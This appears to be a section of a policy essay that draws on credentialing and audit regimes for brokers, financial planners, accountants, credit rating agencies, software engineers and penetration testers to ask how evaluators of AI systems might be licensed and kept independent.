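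The most one-sided cases were "straight-in" requests, which a broker files against the firm where the complaint arose. The customer isn't a party, and the firm may have little reason to resist. Arbitrators granted 2,259 of 2,506 such requests (90%) between January 2019 and August 2023, according to a study by an association of investors' lawyers reported in The DI Wire (2023).

FINRA tightened the process in October 2023. A straight-in request now needs the unanimous approval of three arbitrators. FINRA picks them at random from a specially trained group, and the parties can't strike any of them. Brokers face time limits, and state regulators can attend the hearing. Panels have still approved most of the deletions they decided, with 38 of 62 (61%) in 2024, 69% in 2025, and 46 of 61 (75%) in the first two months of 2026. Brokers may have learned to bring only strong cases, or the arbitrators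 may be growing more lenient.

### Changing regulators

Offenders can also move to a different licence without clearing their record. *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct* (Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson, 2022) found that just over a third of people who left brokerage kept a licence under another regulatory system. They were more likely to switch after serious misconduct, and those who switched with a bad record were more likely to offend again. A disproportionate number ended up in insurance, which each state regulates separately. More than one in ten of the state legislators who oversee insurance regulation had sold insurance or still did.

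In 2018 and 2019 FINRA proposed rules to push high-risk brokers out of the industry, and thousands left. *Regulatory Leakage Among Financial Advisors* (Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson, 2025) found that 98% of those who left were registered with state regulators to sell insurance. Over 90% of the people who moved from brokerage to insurance kept licences to sell annuities, and those who had offended as brokers continued to have higher rates of misconduct. FINRA's records would have shown fewer high-risk brokers even though many of the same people were still advising savers.

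An AI auditor could similarly give up its registration and sell the same tests as a consultant, unless the rules covered the work as well as the title.

### The planner's title

Many advisers also hold a private certification, Certified Financial Planner (CFP), that the law does not require. The CFP Board, which awards the title, markets its holders as more trustworthy than other advisers. CFP Board (2019) reported in July 2019 that most candidates took more than two years to prepare for the demanding exam and that only 61.5% had passed the most recent sitting.

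That statement was a response to a Wall Street Journal investigation. The Journal had compared more than 72,000 profiles on the board's public website with BrokerCheck, according to InvestmentNews' *CFP Board omits thousands of regulatory, criminal problems of its certificants* (2019). The website omitted complaints, or criminal or regulatory problems, that appeared on BrokerCheck for more than 6,300 planners. ThinkAdvisor's *CFP Board Website Omits Complaints, Reg and Criminal History* (2019) adds that more than 60 had filed for bankruptcy in the previous ten years, although the site indicated that they had disclosed no bankruptcies. Only 573 planners on the site had any warning on their profiles, according to Financial Advisor's *CFP Board Advisor Information Omits Negative Information, WSJ Says*.

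The board tested candidates' knowledge itself, but admitted that it had "relied heavily on self-disclosure", along with complaints and news reports, to learn about planners' conduct. Within a day of the article, it promised to check the regulators' databases itself and to set up a task force on enforcement (InvestmentNews, *CFP Board checks certificants against Finra, SEC databases*, 2019).

The new checks turned up potentially relevant history for more than 17,000 planners, and the board decided that about 1,240 required investigation. It generally ignored events more than seven years old and complaints that firms had settled for less than $25,000. A trade magazine repeated the Journal's comparison nearly six years later and found that the number of apparently clean planners with BrokerCheck entries had grown to more than 9,000, out of about 69,000 profiles. In *CFP Board tool buries thousands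 of advisor red flags*, Nicholson-Messmer describes one planner with 96 complaints on BrokerCheck, most of them about unsuitable funds, and no sanction on the board's site. The complaints had ended in settlements without admission of wrongdoing, and all were too old for the board to investigate.

The board argues, with some justification, that BrokerCheck contains many unproven allegations. In one case it cites, arbitrators awarded $1 million to a planner whose firm had wrongly fired him over alleged unauthorised trades. The board's website now links to each planner's BrokerCheck entry, but the link appears well below a prominent statement that the board has found no violations. Critics say the board can't afford to drive away the planners who pay its fees. The evidence doesn't settle whether the board is moved more by money or by caution about unproven claims, but a customer who trusts the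 title alone can miss a warning that a government-backed regulator has already published.

### Britain changes how advisers are paid

British regulators addressed the conflict of interest directly. The Retail Distribution Review, which they began in 2006, led to new rules at the end of 2012. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes the changes in its *Post-implementation review of the Retail Distribution Review* (2014). Advisers had to hold a qualification roughly equal to the first year of a university course, instead of a school-leaving exam. They had to explain their charges more clearly, and they could no longer take commission from the companies whose products they recommended. However, they could keep collecting commission on investments that customers had bought before the ban. Several years later, the regulator still had no immediate plans to stop this, according to Ellis's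 *FCA has 'no immediate plans' to deal with pre-RDR trail commission*.

The consultancy Europe Economics assessed the early results for the regulator. According to the FCA's summary, *Early indications that reforms of financial advice are working*, sales fell for types of product that had paid high commissions and rose for those that had paid little or none. Products and the online platforms that sell them generally became cheaper, but advisers' charges apparently did not. More advisers were taking qualifications beyond the new minimum.

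The number of advisers initially fell from about 40,000 at the end of 2011 to about 31,000 a year later, with especially deep cuts at the banks. A later review by the regulator and the Treasury is more positive, partly because it starts in 2012. By its count, numbers rose from 35,000 that year to 36,400 in 2019, according to Financial Planning Today's *Adviser numbers rise 4% since RDR and FAMR*. The trade had largely recovered from its losses as the rules took effect, but was still smaller than in 2011.

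Small savers had a different problem, because advice costs them a larger share of their savings. If studying a client's finances and recommending an investment takes £1,000 worth of an adviser's time, that is 0.5% of savings for someone with £200,000 but 10% for someone with £10,000. Under the old system, commissions from wealthier customers could help pay for advice to poorer ones, and no customer had to pay an adviser directly. Once advisers had to charge openly, many small savers were unwilling to pay or became unprofitable to advise. People in Britain call the result the "advice gap".

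The government and the regulator began a second review in 2015 to improve access. The share of adults who had received advice rose from 6% (3.1 million people) in 2017 to 8% (4.1 million) in 2019. These figures begin more than four years after the ban, so they don't show how many people had lost access because of it. Assets in automated services, which can handle small accounts cheaply, grew from £0.4 billion in 2016 to £3.2 billion in 2019.

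The commission ban probably did more than the qualifications to change what advisers sold. Better training might have led them to recommend better products, but it would not alone explain why sales shifted away from products that had paid high commission. Product companies could also no longer use commission to compete for advisers, which gave them more reason to compete on price. It is harder to tell how much each rule contributed to the loss of advisers. Some presumably retired instead of studying for a new exam, while others worked for banks that saw little profit in charging small savers a fee. Because both rules began together, comparing the years before and after can't separate their effects. Evidence of either rule's effect on quality is thin, since a cheaper product isn't always a better choice and an extra diploma doesn't prove that its holder gives better advice.

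In 2026 Britain still bans commission on new investments that advisers recommend to individual clients, and still requires the higher qualification. American brokers can still earn commissions, although since 2020 an SEC rule has required them to act in an ordinary customer's best interest when they recommend an investment. Britain's newest rules, which have a start date of April 2026, are meant to narrow the advice gap. They allow authorised firms to offer "targeted support", in which a firm suggests a course of action designed for people in similar circumstances without studying each customer's finances in full. For instance, a firm might suggest that a saver with too much cash in a current account invest some of it. The firm needs the regulator's permission to offer this support, but the customer no longer needs a full session with a qualified adviser to get such a suggestion.

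## Financial auditing: licensed professionals paid by those they check

Britain's commission ban stopped product companies from paying the advisers who recommended their products. Company auditing still depends on a similar payment. A public company chooses and pays the accounting firm that checks its financial statements, while the people who rely on the audit are mostly outsiders, such as investors deciding whether to buy its shares.

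Financial auditing resembles AI evaluation more closely than the other professions do, because AI developers also pay their evaluators and outsiders would suffer most from a missed danger. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi et al., 2024) examines nine existing audit systems, including company audits, for lessons about AI. It cites research showing that private auditors do poor work when they have conflicts of interest with the companies they check.

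Suppose an accounting firm earns $1 million a year in profit from a client and expects to keep it for ten years. Its auditors discover that the client has recorded some sales too early. If they insist on a correction, the client may leave, which would cost the firm up to $10 million. If they let the error pass, there might be a 5% chance of a scandal that costs the firm $50 million, an average loss of $2.5 million, so letting it pass could be more profitable.

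The partner who runs the audit may depend on one client for most of their income, and may fear losing that client more than damaging the firm's reputation. That possibility weakens the traditional reply that a scandal would cost a large firm far more than $50 million because its other clients would leave too.

### The accountant's licence and the firm's oversight

American states license individual accountants. To become a certified public accountant (CPA), a candidate generally needs a degree, at least a year of supervised experience and a pass in a four-part national exam. Despite its name, the credential works as a licence for auditing. Anyone may keep a company's books, but only licensed accountants and their firms may give a formal audit opinion on them. (California's law on AI auditors makes separate provision for accountants.)

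A large company's audit may involve hundreds of people, many of them not yet licensed, and the opinion carries the firm's name. A partner's licence is weak evidence that the firm allows enough time for the work or supports staff who challenge an important client. Until 2002, the profession mostly oversaw its own firms by having them review one another's quality controls.

### Enron

Enron, a Houston energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated several years of profits by more than $500 million in total. It had hidden debts and losses in partnerships, some of which its finance chief ran. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had approved the accounts every year. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work.

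Andersen had plenty of expertise. Carl Bass, one of its technical specialists, repeatedly objected to Enron's accounting. In February 2001, Andersen partners discussing whether to keep Enron as a client noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year. The next month, after Enron had complained about Bass, Andersen took him off Enron matters. In a June 2026 speech, *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, Demetrios Logothetis recalls the common criticism that even when people at Andersen knew the right answer, the firm's system did not reliably ensure that it won out.

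The profession's own reviews had not caught the problem either. A month after Enron's bankruptcy, Andersen announced that it had passed a recent Deloitte review of its quality controls. Clients left Andersen after prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice by shredding Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm in June 2002, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, long after the business had collapsed. The four remaining large firms became harder to punish severely, because closing another would have left big companies with very few auditors. Regulators would face the same difficulty with AI evaluators if only two or three could do the work.

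### What Congress changed

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 reduced the conflict of interest without removing it. Auditors could no longer sell many kinds of consulting to the companies they audited. A committee of independent directors, rather than managers, had to hire the auditor and agree on the fee. The audit firm had to replace the partner in charge after five years. But the company still paid its auditor and could keep the same firm indefinitely.

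The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that some proposals would copy for AI. It registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects their work, and can fine or ban them. The SEC appoints its five members, exactly two of whom must be accountants. According to the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board’s 2026 Budget*, most of its money comes from fees on public companies and brokers, so it does not depend on payments from the firms it inspects.

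The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year, and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors choose a sample of a firm's audits, mostly ones they consider risky and a few at random. They read the working papers, question the staff and send the firm written comments on anything they think it got wrong. The firm replies, and later has 30 days to challenge the draft report.

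The published report counts the audits with the most serious failing, called a Part I.A deficiency. In these audits, the auditor gave an opinion without enough evidence to support it, which does not necessarily mean the accounts were wrong. The report does not name the companies audited, so a reader of the latest one on KPMG can learn that the firm fell short in 8 of the 64 audits inspected, but not which ones (PCAOB, 2026). Criticisms of a firm's overall quality controls stay secret unless the firm fails to fix them within 12 months (PCAOB, 2026).

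### Whether inspections made audits better

Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox counted more than 600 small audit firms that left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. These firms had tended to do worse work than those that stayed, and the auditors who replaced them were more willing to warn that a client might fail. The act therefore drove out many of the weaker auditors, as supporters of a minimum standard would hope.

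Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors of foreign companies whose shares trade in the United States, based on whether their countries allowed PCAOB inspections. Auditors who could face an inspection issued more warnings about failing companies and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients manipulated profits less. Countries that refused inspections may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that the prospect of an inspection changes behaviour.

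Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett studied the effect of inspections, which began at different times for different auditors. Share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected profits after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Their trust may have grown more than any real improvement justified.

Inspections depend on surprise, but KPMG obtained confidential plans showing which of its audits the PCAOB would inspect. After doing badly in inspections, the firm hired a PCAOB inspector, Brian Sweet, in 2015, and he brought a list of KPMG audits due for inspection. Other PCAOB staff, one of whom wanted a job at KPMG, leaked more plans over the next two years. Senior people at the firm used them to review the chosen audits and improve the paperwork before the inspectors arrived. A partner who received leaked information reported it in 2017, and KPMG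 paid the SEC $50 million in 2019.

That settlement also covered cheating on internal training tests. KPMG auditors had shared answers, and some had changed a number in a web link to lower the pass mark, which let them pass with fewer than a quarter of the answers right. In 2022 Ernst & Young (EY) paid $100 million, then the SEC's largest penalty against an audit firm. Dozens of its auditors had shared answers to an ethics exam that many states require for a CPA licence, and EY had withheld evidence of cheating from investigators. In 2024 the PCAOB fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million for widespread cheating.

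Many of the people who cheated on the training tests already held a licence and had to take the courses to keep it. They treated this requirement as a formality, though they may still have audited carefully. The firms ran many of the tests themselves and had little reason to fail their own staff.

### The PCAOB in 2025 and 2026

The PCAOB's latest results for the largest firms are strikingly good. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency:

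| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

EY attributes its result to spending $1 billion on technology and staff. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, is sceptical in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). The overall rate for the four largest firms fell from 20% to 8%, while the earlier trend pointed to between 14% and 17%. Kramer puts the odds of such a fall by chance at 1 in 14,000.

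The regulator had also changed. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have eliminated the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the PCAOB's members and cut its budget. The new chair, Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor, and the SEC's chief accountant, who can rule on firms' appeals against inspection findings, is a former EY partner. The PCAOB had given its previous reports on the four firms the same date. This time the dates ran from 21 May for Deloitte and KPMG to 22 July for EY. Kramer thinks this may mean that firms persuaded the PCAOB to drop some findings, but admits this is speculation because the law keeps the process secret.

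The figures in the table could mean that the auditors got better or that the inspections got easier. BDO and Grant Thornton also improved, and all six firms had begun to improve under the previous members. Kramer's odds rule out luck only if inspectors chose similar audits in both years, and they do not choose at random. Inspectors also remained strict elsewhere, finding faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they checked in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right unless a second inspector repeats some of the checks.

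The PCAOB has been shrinking. Its 2026 budget was $362.1 million, a cut of 9.4%. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports a further cut to $350 million, which still needed the SEC's approval in late November. Its penalties in auditing cases halved in 2025 to $17.6 million, though that was still above the average for the previous five years (JD Supra, *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*). In August 2026 it planned to close the office that represents investors (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026). It has also proposed dropping a rule that would make the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

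Logothetis wants inspectors to focus on firms' quality controls and to use individual audits mainly to check whether those controls work. A reasonable argument for this is that Enron's audit failed partly because Andersen's management overrode its experts. But it is easier for a firm to write a convincing description of its controls than to fake the evidence in an audit file, so the change will help only if inspectors keep reviewing enough files.

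### The Gujarat experiment

Inspections make bad auditing riskier, but the company still chooses and pays its auditor. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when the company does neither. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator, which had required heavily polluting factories to hire environmental auditors since 1996 (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

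On paper, the auditors were well qualified and strictly regulated. Each four-person team needed degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and the regulator recertified it every two years. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for a false report. But a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000 rupees, and factories paid an average of about 24,000 (roughly $500), so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

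The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, and the rest kept hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
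- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these back-checks might happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

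The researchers also back-checked some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors or telling the regulator the results. Auditors there reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for particles in smoke, with 73% of readings just below it. The engineers found that 59% of the factories exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

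The new system cut these false reports by about 80%, though auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit. The improvement did not come from hiring better people. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Within the same firm, auditors with the same degrees and certificates were 18 percentage points less likely to report a legal reading at a factory under the new system than at one under the old system.

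Factories responded by polluting less. Duflo and colleagues found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The dirtiest factories appeared to cut the most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for extreme violations. The share of readings within the legal limits therefore barely rose. The size of the average effect depends partly on a few very dirty factories, and it falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped.

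The experiment can't show how much each part of the system contributed, because the researchers introduced three parts at once. When accuracy pay began in the second year, reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations, which suggests accuracy pay had its own effect. Higher basic pay probably mattered less. Auditors received about 21,000 rupees more than under the old system, but taking real measurements cost them about 26,000 more, so many would have made more money by keeping the fee and inventing the readings. Presumably they didn't because they feared a back-check would catch them. A recent back-check even seemed to make auditors more accurate at factories still under the old system.

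After Enron, three former SEC chairmen urged Congress to make companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress refused. Gujarat's experience suggests that mandatory rotation would not have been enough. Auditors there could work for the same factory for only three years, and they still competed to be lenient. An audit firm that must eventually leave a client still needs a reputation that attracts new ones.

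A government could use the same design for AI by assigning evaluators from an approved pool, paying them from a levy on developers, and having a second team repeat some of their tests. Repeat tests would be harder to arrange than in Gujarat, where auditors and engineers took the same measurements in the same place by a standard method.

### The extra year of college

Gujarat changed auditors' incentives but not their credentials. American states instead required more education of new accountants, while clients continued to pay their auditors. Florida introduced the 150-hour rule in 1983, and other states gradually followed. The rule raised the requirement for new CPAs from 120 college credit hours to 150, in effect from four years to five. In many states the extra credits could be in almost any subject. Existing CPAs were exempt.

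A fifth year of study with $20,000 in tuition costs $75,000 for a student who would otherwise start work at $55,000 a year. If the licence raises pay by $5,000 a year, recovering that cost takes 15 years, without counting interest.

States adopted the rule at different times, which let Barrios (2021), *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, compare accountants who qualified with and without the extra year. Fewer people entered the profession after the rule, and those who stayed away included both strong and weak candidates. Accountants who qualified under the rule did no better on labour-market measures of quality, left public accounting at similar rates and wrote about as well as those who qualified without it. Able students may have stayed away because they had other well-paid career options.

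*Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor Markets* (Sutherland, Uckert and Vetter, 2023) found that entry fell 13% more among minority candidates than among others. Its evidence on parents' incomes and financial aid suggests that the expense was a large part of the reason. A requirement that applied equally to everyone thus excluded more of the people who could least afford it, as the high school diploma had in medicine.

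Meehan and Stephenson studied a partial relaxation of the 150-hour rule, in which some states let candidates take the exam after 120 hours and finish the other 30 before getting a licence. The Institute for Justice lists their study among those that found no effect on quality, measured by exam scores and pass rates. Students who hadn't yet done the extra coursework did about as well in the exam as those who had, so the coursework apparently taught little that the exam tests.

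None of these measures would show whether an accountant is more likely to catch fraud. But the rule's supporters have no good evidence that an extra year of unspecified courses helps accountants catch it either, and Enron's auditors did not fail for lack of education.

States are now loosening the rule. Ohio passed a law in January 2025 that lets candidates replace the fifth year with a second year of work experience, and at least half the states have been creating alternatives, according to Chicago Booth's *Have We Been Overtraining Accountants*. The main reason was a shortage of new accountants. The profession's national association, which had campaigned for the rule, accepted the alternative as firms struggled to recruit. The requirement's costs had fallen on newcomers, and states loosened it only after four decades, when the shortage hurt existing firms.

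### Credit ratings as permits

Credit rating agencies have the same conflict of interest as auditors, and the government made theirs worse. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's give opinions on how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Investors originally paid for these opinions, but in the early 1970s the agencies began charging the borrowers.

In 1975 the SEC began using credit ratings in its rules on how much capital brokers must hold against losses. Brokers could hold less capital against highly rated bonds. To stop them from using an agency that gave everyone top ratings, the SEC counted only the ratings of "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations". It immediately treated the three main agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, as recognised. Other regulators then adopted the category in their rules for banks, insurers and pension funds.

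A recognised rating was now valuable even to an investor who didn't believe it. Suppose an insurer must hold $1 million of capital against a highly rated bond and $10 million against the same bond with a low rating. The insurer will pay more for the bond if it is highly rated, so the borrower will pay an agency for a high rating. The law professor Frank Partnoy has said the agencies sell "regulatory licenses".

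New agencies struggled to compete. The SEC published no clear criteria for recognition, and one of its main tests was whether the market already used an agency's ratings widely. Few borrowers would pay for a rating that regulators ignored, so a newcomer could hardly become widely used without recognition. The SEC recognised only four more agencies over the next 25 years, and mergers had reduced the total to three again by 2000. The first AI evaluators to win a government's approval could gain a similar advantage if the criteria for later applicants rewarded experience that only approved evaluators can get.

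The agencies' worst failure concerned securities made from home loans. Banks could ask several agencies what rating they would give and hire the most generous. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the US government's inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis. Optimism about house prices explains part of this, but researchers have also found signs of a conflict of interest. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one that charged the companies and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more when the first agency had more business at stake.

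Congress had already begun to open the market in 2006 by setting out a formal process for registering as a recognised rating agency. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the main agencies to accept payment upfront, so that a bank could no longer pay only for a rating it liked. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules and the SEC to examine every recognised agency each year.

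The Senate also voted in 2010 for a board that would assign agencies to rate complex securities, much as the researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors. The final law required a study instead, and the SEC never adopted the idea. Borrowers still choose and pay their agencies. About ten agencies now have official recognition, but the three that the SEC recognised in 1975 still issue more than 90% of the ratings in use, partly because many investment funds' own rules mention them by name.

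## Software engineers and security testers: credentials in fast-moving technical work

In June 1998 Texas created a licence for software engineers, which the software industry mostly ignored. Regulation created almost no demand for the licence, whereas borrowers wanted ratings from recognised agencies because regulators' rules required them. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, have relied more on private certificates, which clients often ask for even where the law doesn't require them. In both trades, as in AI evaluation, methods can change faster than an examining body can revise its exam.

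### Texas licenses software engineers

In most American states, only a licensed professional engineer may sell engineering services to the public or use the title "engineer" without restriction. Many programmers called themselves software engineers anyway, and some phoned the Texas engineering board to ask whether this was illegal. Speed (1999), who used to run the board, explains in *What Do You Mean I Can't Call Myself a Software Engineer?* how it tried to give them a legal way to use the title.

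There was no national exam in software engineering, so the board asked for experience. Applicants needed a suitable degree, at least 16 years of engineering work (12 with an accredited engineering degree), and references from nine people, five of them licensed engineers. The board counted software for machinery or power systems as engineering, but not banking software. Employees who worked only on their own employer's products needed no licence, as long as they didn't use the title outside the company.

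The board asked the two main computing societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, to help it design an exam. ACM's council decided in May 1999 that licensing was premature and would not make software more reliable. In June 2000 ACM left a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because the committee's work had become too closely tied to licensing. ACM objected that candidates would have to study fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, and that the public would take a licence as a promise of dependable software, which nobody yet knew how to guarantee.

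After four years, two Rice University professors, Kennedy and Vardi (2002), concluded in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* that the licence had had practically no effect, good or bad. No student had asked them about it, though Rice did rename its software engineering course "software construction". Kennedy and Vardi had been sceptical from the start, but the later exam figures support their conclusion.

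Texas stopped licensing software engineers on experience alone in 2006. Applicants then had to pass an exam in another branch of engineering until a national software exam began in 2013. Ten state boards had supported its creation, according to NCEES, the council that writes licensing exams for engineers. The exam had 81 candidates in its first five yearly sittings. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) reports 15 first-time candidates in April 2017, compared with 317 for chemical engineering. Only 19 people registered for the next sitting, according to NCEES, and the council discontinued the exam after April 2019.

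Part of the problem was that candidates first had to pass a general engineering exam. Collins, an engineering dean who sits on a professional society's licensing committee, acknowledges that many competent software engineers lack the background for it. But a better exam would probably have attracted few candidates too, because few people needed to pass one. About 40% of American civil engineers held a licence in 2001, compared with 10% of electrical engineers. States require a licensed engineer to approve the designs of roads and many other structures, but had no such general rule for software.

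Britain had a similar experience with a voluntary title. Software engineers could become Chartered Engineers by showing enough education, training and responsible experience and passing an interview with a panel of experts. In a sidebar to Speed's article, the consultant Trevor Burridge reports that after about a decade only a small minority had done so. Employers advertised for skills in particular programming languages and rarely mentioned the title, so programmers saw no reason to get it. Because so few people held it, employers had no reason to start asking for it.

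### Whether anyone knew enough to write the exam

ACM had also set up a task force on software whose failure can kill people. The task force unanimously opposed licensing, its chairs report in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (Knight and Leveson, 2002). A licensing exam needs an agreed body of knowledge, and researchers had scientifically tested few software engineering methods. An IEEE committee was trying to write down the essentials but had left out the knowledge specific to safety-critical systems.

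The exam format made this worse. Candidates had challenged subjective marking in court, so the engineering exams had become entirely multiple choice, and every question needed one demonstrably right answer. Examiners took about three years to update an exam, and most states granted licences for life. Someone who had graduated in 1970 and learned nothing since could therefore still be licensed to write safety-critical code.

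Supporters replied that the public could not wait for a complete science of software. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) pointed to the programs that run power grids and dispatch ambulances. Engineers may agree that some ways of writing such programs are bad even if they disagree about which way is best.

The Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer, supports that view. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and several died. The manufacturer had reused software from older models but removed the hardware safety locks that had kept the software's errors from hurting anyone. One programmer had written the software, and the company had tested it poorly. Leveson, who co-wrote the standard account of the accidents, still opposed licensing.

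One of the task force's reasons was that the rules would miss most of the people who mattered. A law like Texas's would have exempted the Therac-25's programmer as an employee of the manufacturer. A licence would also have done little to stop the company from removing the locks. Knight and Leveson suggested several alternatives, including independent inspection of the software itself. AI evaluation is an inspection of that kind, and although it avoids having to judge every engineer's competence, someone still has to decide who is qualified to evaluate.

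### Proposals to license AI engineers

*Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023) revived the idea of licensing for AI engineers. Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, wants everyone who builds AI systems to hold a licence, which would require an accredited education. A body of AI engineers would write a binding code of practice and could suspend or expel people who broke it. Anyone harmed by careless work could sue the engineer for malpractice.

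The proposal relies on practitioners knowing things that legislators do not. A statute can require red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave, but engineers can tell a serious attempt from a perfunctory one more easily than legislators can, and they can revise their guidance when methods change. Sharma also expects a licence to protect engineers from their managers. An engineer told to skip a safety check could refuse because skipping it would put the licence at risk.

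Accounting is a discouraging test of that argument. Enron's auditors were licensed, but Arthur Andersen still sidelined the specialist who objected. A licence gives an engineer a reason to refuse, but the employer can look for a more compliant licence holder. The protection works only if the licensing body punishes people who comply, and medical boards have often been reluctant to punish their own members.

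Sharma anticipates the objection that AI has no settled standards, and replies that medicine began with crude rules against the worst practices and developed detailed guidelines later. Sharma adds that some people build AI models without understanding basic statistics. This is a good argument for a minimum standard of conduct but a weaker one for controlling entry to the field, because a court or regulator could penalise plainly careless work by someone with no licence.

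The scope of the licence is a bigger problem. Sharma would let the licensing body define "AI engineering", so that the definition could change with the technology. But that would let licence holders decide which of their competitors need a licence, a power that North Carolina's dentists used against teeth-whitening kiosks. Sharma admits that the system could create protectionist barriers and "extortionary insurance regimes", but considers the other forms of AI regulation worse. Sharma also claims that licensing would increase competition, since licensed engineers could leave a large developer and show investors their credentials. That might help licence holders but disadvantage talented people who lack the required degree.

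The two sides also disagree about malpractice law. Knight and Leveson reported that courts had rejected malpractice suits against software engineers because their profession was not licensed. They feared that licensing would invite such suits, and that juries and insurers would gradually come to decide what counted as good engineering. Insurance could also be expensive, since premiums in some professions had reached $50,000 a year. Sharma expects employers to pay for it and argues that a malpractice standard would protect engineers. A court would ask whether the engineer had followed the customary practice of competent colleagues, so a bad outcome alone would not prove negligence.

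Bryan Choi, a law professor at Ohio State University, thinks courts can apply that standard even if the profession has no licence. In *Software as a Profession* (2020), Choi argues that the standard suits software because experts disagree about how to write safe code, so a court has no single correct method to enforce. In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Choi is more reluctant to extend that leniency to AI. Choi reasoned that people already depended on ordinary software but could still do without AI, so for the time being its builders should pay for the harm it causes, however careful they were. That premise has weakened since 2024 as more people have come to rely on AI. A standard based on custom would demand little of AI evaluators today, because they have few settled customs.

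### What security testers' credentials examine

Suppose a hospital hires a penetration tester. They agree in writing which systems the tester may attack and when. The tester looks for a way in, sees how far it leads, and writes a report explaining how to repeat each attack and fix each weakness. If the report lists only two minor problems, the hospital can't easily tell whether its network is secure or the tester gave up early.

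Several credentials are supposed to help the hospital choose. OffSec awards the OSCP and EC-Council awards the Certified Ethical Hacker title; both are training companies. CREST, a British non-profit, certifies individual testers and accredits the firms that employ them. The UK Cyber Security Council awards chartered titles, and Singapore requires a licence.

| Credential | Who holds it | What the examiners check | Renewal |
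|---|---|---|---|
| OSCP | A person | Breaking into practice machines in about 24 hours, then writing a report | None for the original; every three years for the newer OSCP+ |
| Certified Ethical Hacker | A person | 125 multiple-choice questions | Every three years, through continuing education |
| CREST certified tester | A person | Written questions and practical attacks | Every three years, by exam |
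| CREST membership | A firm | Testing methods, data security and staff | Yearly, with a fuller review every three years |
| Chartered Cyber Security Professional | A person | Evidence of experience, and an interview with peers | Yearly registration, with continuing training |
| Singapore's licence | A firm or freelancer | Honesty and finances; from 2027, also the licensee's own security | Every two years at first, now every five |

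A practical exam is closer to the job than a multiple-choice one, but candidates know that the examiners have left a way in, so they keep looking until they find it. A real client's network may have no obvious hole, and the tester has to decide when to stop. The chartered title relies on peers' judgement of past work, which can cover that kind of decision but leaves more room for favouritism. It also has a source of demand that the older engineering title lacked in software, because Britain's National Cyber Security Centre requires the leaders of teams that test government systems to hold a suitable title from the council.

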